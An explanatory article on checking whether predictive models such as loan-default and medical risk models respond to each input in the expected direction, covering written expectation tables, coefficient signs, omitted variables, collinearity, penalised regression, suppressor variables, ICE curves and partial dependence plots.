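# Checking whether a trained model responds to its inputs in sensible directions

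## What a direction check asks, and how to write down the expected answers

Banks, hospitals and insurers use predictive models to turn facts about a person into a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will die. Builders fit a model to records of past cases and usually judge it by how well it predicts other cases they held back. A model can pass that test and still respond to a fact in the wrong direction. One model of pneumonia deaths, for example, rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than patients without it. A direction check can catch such errors. The checker writes down whether the prediction should rise, fall or stay the same when one fact about the case changes, then compares that answer with what the prediction does.

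A direction check on a small model takes an afternoon. But people use "direction" to mean at least three different things, and anyone who looks at the model's responses before deciding what to expect can justify almost any result.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender predicts default from three inputs: an applicant's number of late payments, yearly income and current debt, with money in thousands. An input, or feature, is any quantity the model receives. The model is

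log-odds of default = −1 + 0.5 × late payments − 0.02 × income + 0.03 × debt

The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds value z corresponds to a default probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This function is increasing, so anything that raises the log-odds also raises the probability.

An applicant with 2 late payments, an income of 50 and a debt of 20 has log-odds of −1 + 1 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4, which is a probability of 40%. One more late payment raises the log-odds to 0.1 and the probability to 52%. For an applicant with no late payments, an income of 100 and no debt, a first late payment raises the probability only from 5% to 8%. The direction is the same for both applicants but the size is very different, which is one reason to treat direction and size separately.

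The fixed rule that takes the inputs to the output is the prediction function, usually written f. Here f is additive on the log-odds scale, meaning it is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. The direction of one input therefore cannot depend on the values of the others. Many models are not additive. Suppose the lender adds a fourth term, −0.0008 × income × debt. Each extra thousand of debt now changes the log-odds by 0.03 − 0.0008 × income, which is +0.014 for someone who earns 20 and −0.01 for someone who earns 50. More debt raises the predicted risk of the poorer applicant and lowers that of the richer one, so debt no longer has a single direction. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as debt and income do here.

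### Three questions that share a word

Even without interactions, a loan officer who says that debt "increases default" could be answering any of these:

1. Response: if the debt figure on an application goes up and nothing else on it changes, does the model's predicted risk go up?
2. Association: in the lender's records, did borrowers with more debt default more often?
3. Causal effect: if a borrower took on more debt, would that borrower become more likely to default?

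*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each of these separately by stating what would make an input irrelevant. An input is irrelevant to the response if one could write f without it, which can be established without data. It is irrelevant by association if it is statistically independent of the outcome, either alone or once the other inputs are known. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values would not change the outcome's distribution. The paper also defines predictive irrelevance, where leaving out the input does not worsen the best achievable predictions. These definitions concern whether an input matters at all, but its sign can also differ between these senses.

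For example, suppose the loan model's probabilities are exactly right and the lender has only two sorts of borrower, all with one late payment. Half earn 30 and owe 5, and the other half earn 100 and owe 30. The low earners default 28% of the time and the high earners 17%. In the records, the borrowers with more debt default less often, even though f rises with debt for every applicant. This is because the high earners have enough income to outweigh what they owe.

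An input can also have no association with the outcome on its own and still change the model's output whenever it changes. Raskutti and colleagues use a standard example with two coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Turning the first coin from tails to heads raises the outcome if the second shows tails and lowers it if the second shows heads. These effects cancel on average, so the first coin alone has no association with the outcome.

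The causal effect of a change in an input can differ from the change in the model's output. Suppose a borrower who would have had 2 late payments sets up automatic payments and has only 1. The model's output falls from 40% to 29%. If a low bank balance caused the late payments, the balance is still low, and the real risk may not have changed. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes the same gap in models of energy. Personnel had no causal link to energy, but the two were strongly correlated through size, so the models gave the personnel variable substantial importance.

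Authors confuse these questions in published papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that divide a prediction among the inputs, collects examples from applied papers, including claims that a feature "caused" a prediction and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. No standard method of this kind supports either claim without strong extra assumptions. The questions sometimes have the same answer. If somebody assigned the input at random, for instance, association and causal effect are either both present or both absent, but lenders do not assign debt at random.

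### Why test accuracy settles none of them

Suppose that in the lender's records everyone's income happens to be exactly five times their debt. The loan model then has a twin:

log-odds of default = −1 + 0.5 × late payments + 0.01 × income − 0.12 × debt

Income is five times debt for every applicant in those records, so the two formulas give the same predictions and have identical test accuracy: −0.02 × 5 + 0.03 and 0.01 × 5 − 0.12 both equal −0.07 per thousand of debt. But in the twin, higher income raises the risk and higher debt lowers it. For the applicant above, whose income of 50 is only 2.5 times the debt of 20, the original model predicts 40% and the twin predicts 13%. Real inputs are seldom this closely related, but a weaker relationship is enough to allow several different functions whose accuracies differ by less than a test set can detect.

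High accuracy does not even imply that a model's inputs are associated with the outcome. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately built a bad model of who passes the American bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, ignoring grades, class rank and all other inputs. It is right 93.7% of the time. A rule with no inputs, which predicts that everyone passes, is right 94.8% of the time because most candidates pass. Accuracy is even weaker evidence about causal effects, because held-back cases usually come from the same records as the training cases. Whatever made personnel and energy go together in the training cases also makes them go together in the held-back cases, so a model that relies on that association still scores well.

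Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, add that a test score is an average. A model can approve a large fraudulent loan, or misjudge a kind of case missing from both the training and test sets, without visibly losing accuracy. They treat the expectation that a loan score increases with income as a property the lender has to check separately from accuracy.

### What an entry needs

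"Income should lower the risk" is too loose to check. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows what people assume when a statement about a model is this loose. A bank turns down a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She assumes that $15,000 would also work, and that it won't matter if she is 34 by the time she has saved the money. Neither assumption follows from what the bank told her, and a complex model can violate both. The paper proposes a card that states the conditions. One card, for a model fitted to German credit data, recommends that an applicant build up savings of 100 Deutsche marks. It also states that any larger sum would work as long as the applicant opens no checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that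 a change of job might.

Each expectation should be worded just as precisely, and written down before anyone has seen what the model does. Besides the sign, each entry should name the inputs that stay fixed, because leaving them out is the easiest way to confuse the response with the association. For the two sorts of borrower above, "risk falls as debt rises" is true if income can change with debt and false if income is fixed. The entry also needs a range, since few expectations hold for every value of an input, and any exceptions the expert already knows of. It should give its source too, because a rule in the lender's credit policy and one officer's hunch should not be equally easy to revise when the model's behavior contradicts them.

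The last item is how large a violation must be to matter. Predictions from models built from decision trees change in small steps, and a curve that should rise may dip by a fraction of a percentage point. The lender should decide beforehand whether such dips count as violations. One sensible rule is to count any dip that can move an applicant across the approval cut-off. The invented example in the table below uses simple thresholds in percentage points.

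| Input | Expected direction of predicted risk | Held fixed | Range | Known exceptions | Source | Violation that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Rises | Income, debt | 0 to 10 | None | Credit policy and repayment records | Any fall of more than 1 point |
| Income (thousands) | Falls | Late payments, debt | 10 to 150 | May level off above 100 | Affordability rules | A rise of more than 2 points over a step of 10 |
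| Debt (thousands) | Rises | Late payments, income | 0 to 80 | Zero debt can mean no credit history, so risk may be higher at 0 than at 1 | Two senior loan officers | A fall of more than 2 points over a step of 10 |
| Age (a candidate for the next version) | No expected sign | All other inputs | 18 to 90 | Not applicable | The officers disagree | None set; record the curve and ask why it has its shape |

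Age belongs in the table too, marked "no expected sign". Young applicants have short records and older ones may be about to retire, so the officers have no good reason to insist on either direction. If the form forces them to pick one, the check will raise false alarms or, worse, approve a curve because it matches a guess. "No expected sign" also differs from "should stay flat". An application's serial number should not affect the prediction, so any response beyond rounding error is a violation. A lender may also want predictions to stay flat when a protected attribute such as race changes. Raskutti and colleagues interpret individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions, as requiring this.

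The loan model's signs all agree with the table, and because the model is additive and each term is a straight line, they agree for every applicant. But the model can't represent the exception in the debt row. A straight line can't turn up at zero, so the model gives applicants with no debt the lowest risk, other things equal. If the officers are right about people without a credit history, the model underestimates their risk, and a list of only plus and minus signs would not have shown this.

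No table of this kind will be complete. Inouye and colleagues note that a model's expected behaviour is hard to specify in advance, and their method uses a computer to search for the most unusual curves, such as those furthest from a steady rise or fall. They also suggest that an organisation replacing an old model can draw its expectations from a linear model whose coefficients domain experts have already checked one by one. Reviewers can then start where the new model differs most from the linear one.

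### Why the expectation comes first

The case for writing entries early rests on how people examine a model without them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists examine a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For one fault, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. Six participants had an additive model with a chart for each input, and five had another model with SHAP, a tool that scores each input's share of a prediction. Both models were right about 90% of the time on test data.

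Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd about age, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted issues but rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another said it was hard to judge a tool's output "if I go in without a hypothesis", which is the reason to write the expected answers in the table first.

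Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same data. Roughly half saw charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment than respondents who saw the correct charts. Across all groups, about two thirds gave a favourable rating. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis on the charts of single inputs, which are the charts used to read off a direction. Some free-text answers justified the model's predictions after the fact. One respondent approved of the model predicting higher earnings for widowed people because they are "more likely to inherit assets", but the loss of a second income would have explained the opposite prediction just as well.

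In a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found that people with static explanation charts spent a fifth of the time on the task and gave answers 17% less accurate than those of people without the charts. Interactive versions did not fix the problem.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a credit model. Four of them took the sign of a SHAP score as a direction. If a feature had counted against the applicant, they inferred that changing its value in a particular direction would help, which the score cannot establish. The team then ran an online study with 316 participants. Some saw SHAP scores, and others saw ICE curves, which trace the output for one applicant as one input varies and so do show a direction. Six of the ten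 test questions could not be answered from the explanation shown, and participants could tick "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who had only the explanation and a brief note about it correctly ticked that option 28.7% of the time with SHAP and 16.4% with ICE. A chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show, and then supplied one that could, raised these figures to 65.7% and 60.6%.

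Extra information about a model can mislead people even when all of it is true. Correll and colleagues showed their bar-exam model to 83 people in three versions. The fullest version added accuracy statistics, histograms and profiles of similar candidates, none of which disclosed that the model used only race and gender. Nobody in any group worked out this rule, but people who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the barest version.

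Explanations can also make professionals more confident without reliably improving their decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of Shapley scores, the family that includes SHAP, with no explanation. It used 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including fraud analysts. None of the eight variants reliably improved decision accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half.

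The wider evidence is less one-sided than the studies described here. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations help as mixed, and cites studies in which they reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Some respondents in the 2020 survey also used the charts as intended and asked what was happening to the 37- and 38-year-olds. None of the experiments above compared people who wrote down their expectations first with people who did not, so the benefit of doing so is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because a data scientist whose notes read "income rises with age until about 50, no jumps" would have to explain the spike at 38 or cross out the note.

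### When the expectation is the mistake

The opposite danger is that the expert is wrong and the model is right. There appears to be no good count of how often this happens, but an example shows how it can. A 2024 paper by Kaur and colleagues uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts that a certain 37-year-old passenger survived. Older passengers were generally less likely to survive, so one might expect the prediction to flip if this passenger were 70. That expectation is wrong, because the passenger travelled first class.

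The loan officers could also go wrong by entering an association in a row meant for a response. Suppose they correctly remember that their heavily indebted clients seldom defaulted (the 17% against 28% in the earlier example), and so enter "falls" in the debt row, where income is held fixed. The model will then fail the check for every applicant, and changing it to match their entry would make it worse.

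A written expectation can also bias the checker. One person whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed settled on an interpretation of the ICE curves, found that the SHAP scores made no sense to him or her, and disregarded them. A checker with a table could disregard the model's behaviour in the same way. So when the model and an entry disagree, the checker should investigate both, and the lender should keep the original wording, with a date, next to any revision. A checker who rewrites the debt row because the model's curve looks convincing has done what the data scientist did with age 38. The reason for a revision must come from a source other than the curve that prompted it, such as the repayment records, a third loan officer or a published study.

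## Reading the signs of coefficients

Once the lender has a table of expected directions, the easiest way to test a linear or logistic model against it is to read the coefficients, the numbers that multiply the inputs. In a linear model, a coefficient is the change in the output when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. In a logistic regression such as the loan model, it is the change in the log-odds. The coefficient of 0.5 on late payments means that each additional late payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

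Even experts get coefficients with signs they can't explain. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects forty examples from economics, including some in which the model is fine and the economist has misread it.

### What stays the same

One of Kennedy's models predicted house prices and had a negative coefficient on having a family room. The model also included floor area, so the coefficient compared houses of equal size, where having a family room means smaller bedrooms or no dining room. The predicted effect of adding a 600-square-foot family room is the family-room coefficient plus 600 times the floor-area coefficient. Another of his models predicted a lower price for a young racehorse if its mother had won more races. That model also included the mother's winnings in dollars, so it compared horses whose mothers had earned the same amount. A mother that needed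 more wins to earn that amount had presumably won races with smaller prizes.

*Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing* (Vanhove, 2021) describes coefficients in a way that prevents most mistakes in reading their signs. A coefficient is the model's estimate of the difference in average outcome between two large groups of cases that differ by one unit in one input and match on all the others. Suppose a model of children's writing in a foreign language has a negative coefficient on age, although the older children in the sample write better. If the inputs also include vocabulary, motivation and earlier exposure to the language, the coefficient compares older children with younger ones who match them on all three, and it is not very surprising if the older ones do worse.

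A coefficient compares groups that differ in one input and match on the others, but sometimes no such groups can exist. Vanhove imagines a model that rates texts by their number of words, their number of different words and the ratio of the two. The number of words can't change while the other two stay fixed. Its coefficient still describes the prediction function correctly, since a computer can evaluate the function at any three numbers, but it doesn't describe a difference between real texts. Holding the other inputs fixed also doesn't turn a coefficient into a causal effect. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading a whole table of coefficients as causal effects.

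### Coding, interactions and squared terms

A checker also has to know what the numbers in the data stand for. If a survey uses small numbers for high confidence, confident consumers will seem to spend less. Kennedy describes economists who spent an entire seminar explaining a wrong sign, then learned that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. Changing units doesn't affect the sign; measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars just divides its coefficient by 1,000. Taking the logarithm of income also preserves the direction, but using 1/income reverses it.

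For a categorical input such as housing, each coefficient is a comparison with the category the modeller chose as the reference. Suppose renters have log-odds of default 0.3 above those of owners, and people who live with their parents have log-odds 0.5 above those of owners. The coefficient for renters is +0.3 if owners are the reference and −0.2 if people who live with their parents are the reference, but the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

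Inputs that are combinations of one another cause similar trouble. Suppose growth = a × male education + b × female education, where a and b are both positive, and the gap is male minus female education. The gap's coefficient is −b if the model's other input is male education, and +a if it is female education. Kennedy notes that some of the conflicting signs in published work on education and growth arose because researchers skipped this algebra.

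When two inputs interact, no single coefficient gives the direction of either one's effect. If y = 2x − 3xz, the slope in x is 2 − 3z, so the coefficient 2 is the slope only at z = 0. The slope is zero at z = 2/3 and negative above it. If every case in the data has z above 2/3, y falls as x rises in all of them, even though the software prints +2. Many modellers subtract the average from each input before fitting, which also changes the printed coefficient. If z averages 1 and w = z − 1, the same function is y = −x − 3xw, and the coefficient on x is −1.

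Kennedy cites a model of economics exam scores in which students' grade average had a negative coefficient and the product of grade average and attendance had a positive one. For the vast majority of students, the positive term outweighed the negative one, so a higher grade average meant a higher predicted score, as expected.

A squared term has the same effect, since x² is x interacting with itself. The slope of ax + bx² is a + 2bx. One house-price model had a negative coefficient on the number of rooms and a positive one on its square, which seems to imply that an extra room makes a small house cheaper. If the terms are −40 × rooms + 5 × rooms², the slope is −40 + 10 × rooms, which is negative only below four rooms. If the data contain hardly any houses that small, the falling part of the curve is a by-product of fitting a parabola to the larger ones. The checker can use the range in each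 table entry to calculate the slope at both ends, for several values of any interacting input, and compare those slopes with the expected sign.

### A sign that flips when an input is left out

Suppose y = x − 3z, and z tends to rise by 0.5 when x rises by 1. A model with both inputs has a coefficient of +1 on x. If the modeller leaves z out, the fitted slope on x also includes the effect of the accompanying change in z, so it becomes 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. In general, the slope without z is x's coefficient in the full model plus the product of z's coefficient and the slope of z on x. The sign flips when that product has the opposite sign to x's coefficient and is larger in magnitude.

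Both answers are correct. The +1 is how y changes with x among cases that have the same z, and the −0.5 is how y changes with x when z varies as it usually does. Someone who knows x but not z and wants to predict y should use −0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to the lender whose borrowers either earn 30 and owe 5 or earn 100 and owe 30. Between the two groups, income rises by 2.8 for each unit of debt. A model given debt but not income therefore has a coefficient of 0.03 − 0.02 × 2.8 = −0.026 on debt, and it predicts both groups' default rates as well as the full model does. (The formula is usually only approximate in logistic regression, but it is exact with two groups.) Yet this smaller model would lower the predicted risk of an applicant who took on more debt without earning more.

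A simulation by UCLA OARC, the university's research computing office, has 100 cases and two inputs with a correlation of 0.55. On its own, x1 has a slope of +0.235. With x2 in the model, x1's coefficient is −0.225 and x2's is 0.837. The original slope equals x1's new coefficient plus x2's coefficient times the correlation: −0.225 + 0.837 × 0.55 = 0.235. Adding x2 therefore reverses the sign. The accompanying text attributes the reversal to a missing squared term, but x1's coefficient is still −0.22 when that term is included. Kennedy gives an example from a survey in which women who smoked were more likely than non-smokers to be alive 20 years later. The smokers were younger, and adding age to the model explained this result.

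*S-values* (Leamer, 2015) restates a theorem from 1975 that leaving one input out of a linear regression cannot reverse the sign of another input's coefficient if the other input has a larger t-value in absolute size. An input's t-value is its coefficient divided by the standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample. In the UCLA simulation, the t-values are −5.2 for x1 and 19.5 for x2, so dropping x2 could reverse the sign of x1's coefficient, but dropping x1 could not reverse the sign of x2's.

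A larger t-value makes a sign reversal possible but does not guarantee it. For two inputs, Leamer shows that the coefficient of x1 changes sign between the two models exactly when ρ × r2 / r1 is greater than 1, where r1 and r2 are the inputs' correlations with the outcome and ρ is the correlation between the inputs. In the simulation, this value is 0.55 × 0.87 / 0.29, or about 1.7.

Dropping inputs one at a time can miss some reversals. Let y = x − z1 − z2, where each z rises by 0.6 per unit of x and the two are otherwise unrelated. The slope on x is +1 in the full model, +0.4 without either z, and −0.2 without both. Leamer conjectured that the full regression and the one-at-a-time omissions would reveal all the possible signs, but this example contradicts the conjecture as worded. In *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*,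 Knaeble and Dutter (2015) use the share of variance that inputs explain to identify directions that stay the same when the model changes. An unrecorded input has no t-value, but Masten and Poirier have studied how strong such an input would have to be to reverse a sign.

### Other causes on Kennedy's list

Kennedy considers omitted inputs among the most important causes of unexpected signs, but a single outlier can also produce one. Across the fifty US states and the District of Columbia, infant mortality was higher where there were more doctors per head. The District has pockets of extreme poverty and, because it is the capital, a great many doctors. Removing the District resolved the problem. Selection can also produce an unexpected sign. States that spent more on education had lower average scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, probably because a larger share of their students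 took it.

In other examples the outcome affects the input. Cities with more crime hire more police, so a model of crime can have a positive coefficient on police numbers even if police reduce crime. More officers may also record more of the crime that happens. Kennedy calls the sign wrong because an economist wants to know the effect of hiring police. Someone who only wants to predict next year's recorded crime may have no reason to change the sign.

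If an input is expected to have no effect, a coefficient of either sign is wrong. One study found a significant difference in weight gain between schoolchildren who received free milk and a control group, partly because of their clothes. Teachers had tended to give the milk to poorer children. The researchers weighed everyone in winter clothing at the start and spring clothing at the end, and the wealthier children's winter clothes were heavier, so changing clothes reduced their measured weight more.

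Kennedy treats a significantly wrong sign as a failed test of the model, which should start an investigation. The danger is that the investigator keeps adjusting the model until the sign comes right. A study of weather and share prices shows how easy that is. The coefficient on bad weather was positive when "bad" meant full cloud cover and humidity above 70%. It became negative when "bad" meant cloud cover above 80% or humidity outside the range of 25% to 75%. If the investigation finds nothing, Kennedy advises trying to publish the result, since the theory behind the expected sign may need to change.

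### Does collinearity produce wrong signs?

Many modellers blame an unexpected sign on collinearity, where some inputs are so closely related that their contributions are hard to separate. Kennedy lists it among the causes and gives the prices of coffee and tea as an example. Franses and Heij (2002) disagree in *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity*. They argue that wrong signs can come from correlations between the inputs in the model and inputs missing from it, and that dropping one of the collinear inputs is not a valid cure. A wrong sign should make the researcher question the model rather than the data.

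Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether "wrong" describes the estimate from one sample or the average over many. Vanhove simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases from the rule outcome = 0.4 × x1 + 1.9 × x2 + noise, with a correlation of 0.98 between the inputs and a noise standard deviation of 3.5. The estimates for x1 were often negative, but they averaged 0.4. If each input has a standard deviation of 1, which fits Vanhove's plots, the standard error for x1 is about 2.5 and roughly 44% of samples give a negative sign. With uncorrelated inputs, the standard error is 0.5 and the sign is still wrong in about 21% of samples. Collinearity also widens the confidence interval. A typical interval for the correlated inputs would run from about −4.6 to 5.4, which is clearly too wide to establish the sign.

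A missing input gives no such warning. If the truth is y = x − 3z and the model lacks z, more data will only bring the estimated slope on x closer to −0.5, although the true slope is 1. Franses and Heij are right about where the estimates settle, but a modeller with fifty cases may still see what the common view describes.

The two problems can also combine. Winship and Western (2016) point out that near-collinearity magnifies small errors in the model. Suppose something missing from Vanhove's model has a covariance of −0.05 with x1 and none with x2. This shifts x1's coefficient by −0.05 if the inputs are uncorrelated, but by −0.05 / (1 − 0.98²), or about −1.26, if their correlation is 0.98. The larger shift turns a coefficient of +0.4 into about −0.9, however large the sample.

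Dropping x2 would give x1 a stable coefficient of about 0.4 + 1.9 × 0.98 = 2.3, but that coefficient describes how the outcome changes with x1 when x2 is free to vary. More data would help in estimating the separate coefficients, as would cases in which the inputs diverge, or further inputs that explain some of the noise. If sampling noise has given the lender's model a negative coefficient on debt, collinearity explains the wrong sign, but until the model is refitted with better data, it will still predict a lower risk for an applicant whose debt rises while income stays the same.

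### What ridge and lasso do to signs

A common way to make coefficients less noisy is to penalise large ones. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error plus λ times the sum of their squares, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lasso uses the sum of their absolute values instead. Neither penalty depends on a coefficient's sign, but either can change the signs of the fitted coefficients.

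In the UCLA simulation, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the ridge coefficient on x1 has the same sign as (1 + λ) × r1 − ρ × r2, or (1 + λ) × 0.29 − 0.55 × 0.87. Here λ is the penalty, r1 and r2 are the correlations of x1 and x2 with the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between x1 and x2. The coefficient is negative without a penalty but turns positive once λ passes about 0.7, which is the sign x1 has on its own, even though x2 is still in the model. Leamer shows that, in general, a strong penalty of this kind moves the signs towards those of the simple correlations. With lasso, the negative coefficient instead shrinks to exactly zero as the penalty grows and stays there, so the model stops responding to x1.

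In Vanhove's collinear samples, ridge regression pushed the estimates for the weaker input away from zero and those for the stronger input towards it. Ridge estimates vary less between samples, which helps prediction and makes accidental signs rarer. But a sensible sign in a heavily penalised model may only reflect the input's association with the outcome. The penalty also depends on the units of the inputs. Switching income from thousands of dollars to dollars makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller and so nearly exempts it from the penalty, which is why modellers usually standardise their inputs first.

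### Inputs that only cancel noise

A coefficient can be large, stable and accurately estimated even when its input has no association with the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a signal, x1 = signal + noise, and x2 = noise, where the noise is independent of the signal. The best weights are +1 on x1 and −1 on x2, because x1 − x2 equals the signal. But a model that received only x2 could do no better than guess. An input like x2 is called a suppressor variable.

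Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) wrote *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* because brain researchers were reading large weights as evidence that a region took part in a task. A channel with a large weight might record only the heartbeat, which the model uses to remove noise from another channel. In another of their examples, two classes differ in x1 and not in x2, but the best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x1, 0.04 for x2 and 0.92 for the weighted sum. Filtering out the noise requires those weights, so they are not fitting errors. A weight's sign can even be the opposite of the true direction of a channel's activity. Penalties don't fix this, since a model with few non-zero weights may still put one on a suppressor, an input that helps only by cancelling noise in other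 inputs.

For linear models, their remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. This covariance equals the variance of the signal for x1 and zero for x2, because x2 is noise that doesn't covary with the signal. In a simulation with a known pattern, the maps recovered this way correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the raw weights.

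Attribution methods such as SHAP have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved this for two inputs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Only x1 contains information about the class, and both inputs contain noise, with correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2. The best weight on x2 is −c × s1 / s2 times the weight on x1. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the two weights are almost equal in size. SHAP and several other popular methods give x2 a non-zero score, and its partial dependence plot slopes. The covariance remedy gives zero, as does a curve that averages the predictions of cases that actually have each value of x2, because both take account of how the inputs vary together. The proof covers a linear model with normally distributed noise, and the team leaves interactions to future work.

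Experiments support this. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation methods on small synthetic images, and most of them highlighted a corner that contained only noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the covariance remedy to non-linear models by applying it in the neighbourhood of a single case.

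The weight of −1 is the right thing to read when checking how the model responds to x2. If x2 rises by one and x1 stays the same, the output falls by one. The critics do not deny this. The image study defines influence on the model separately from association with the outcome, and criticizes inferring association from influence.

The expert's expectation must also describe how the prediction responds to one input when the others are fixed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts better if it subtracts the normal value for the patient's age. If, for example, normal pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age, the weights for pressure and age are in the ratio +1 to −0.5. A doctor who wrote "stays flat" in the age row would fail this model, although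 it is correct, because an older patient with the same blood pressure is less far above normal. The entry should have been "falls, with blood pressure fixed".

A weight on a protected attribute is ambiguous in the same way. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be favouring one sex, or it may be correcting for a difference between the sexes that distorts another input, such as a test score. A reviewer can't tell which from the weight alone and also needs to know how the inputs are related in the data. The model also relies on that relationship staying the same. If a hospital replaces the sensor behind x2 and the new one picks up different noise, the model will subtract noise that x1 never contained, and may predict worse than it would from x1 alone.

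## Sweeping one input at a time

A random forest or a neural network has no single coefficient for debt whose sign a checker could read. But a checker can change the debt on an application, keep every other input the same and run the model again. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction of the response for that application. A sweep repeats this over a range of debt amounts. It works for any model that accepts inputs and returns an output.

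### Running a sweep

1. Choose the cases, such as 500 applications drawn at random from recent records.
2. Choose a grid, which is a list of values for the input, all within the range found in the records.
3. Take one case and replace its value of the input with the first grid value. Leave its other inputs as they are.
4. Run the model, record the output, and repeat for the rest of the grid.
5. Plot the outputs against the grid values, join the points, and go on to the next case.

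Each case produces one line. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named it an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. If v is a grid value and cᵢ stands for all the other inputs of case i, the curve is

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ)

The grid can consist of equal steps, random draws from the observed values, or quantiles, which put the same number of cases between neighbouring grid points. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, point out that random draws and quantiles roughly follow the input's real distribution, so a few extreme values don't put much of the grid where there are few cases. But the lender's table defines violations over steps of 10, so equal steps are more convenient for debt. With equal steps, the plot should also show how the applicants' debts are distributed. Goldstein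 and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value, and the rest of the curve describes hypothetical applicants.

Some models receive overlapping information in two inputs. If the lender's model takes both debt and the ratio of debt to income, the checker has to decide whether to recalculate the ratio during a sweep of debt. Recalculating it shows how the model responds when an applicant reports a different debt. If the ratio is held fixed, the sweep tests applications in which it no longer matches the applicant's debt and income.

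A sweep can find a violation, but it covers only the chosen cases and grid values, so it can't prove that there are none.

### How an average can cancel opposite directions

Nobody can read 500 lines at a glance. The usual summary is their average, the partial dependence plot (PDP), which dates from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*:

PDP(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)]

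If the output rises with slope +1 for half the cases and falls with slope −1 for the other half, the average slope is zero and the partial dependence plot is flat, just as it would be if the model ignored the input.

The loan model with an interaction between income and debt can do this. Its log-odds change by 0.03 − 0.0008 × income for each extra thousand of debt. If half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 55, the slopes are +0.014 and −0.014, so the PDP for debt is exactly flat on the log-odds scale.

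On the probability scale, the same PDP rises. For applicants with one late payment, increasing debt from 0 to 80 raises the predicted risk for low earners from 29% to 55% and lowers it for high earners from 17% to 6%, so the average rises from 23% to 31%. Each ICE curve has the same direction on both scales, but their average may not, so a checker who reports the direction of a PDP should also report the scale.

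Friedman wrote that a PDP describes an input's effect completely if the input's contribution is either added to or multiplied by a function of the other inputs. If it is multiplied, the PDP shows the right direction for every case only if that function's sign doesn't change from case to case. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data that violate this condition, in which the outcome had a slope of −5 in the second input when the third was negative and +5 otherwise. They trained a boosted-tree model on 1,000 cases, and its PDP for the second input suggested that the input hardly mattered. The ICE curves, however, formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. Friedman had suggested a similar precaution, drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing them with the average.

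Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of 156 patients from a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PDP for treatment was flat, but switching individual patients from therapy to the drug changed their predicted depression scores by −3 to +3 points, a range that matters clinically. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

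### Centred curves and shares

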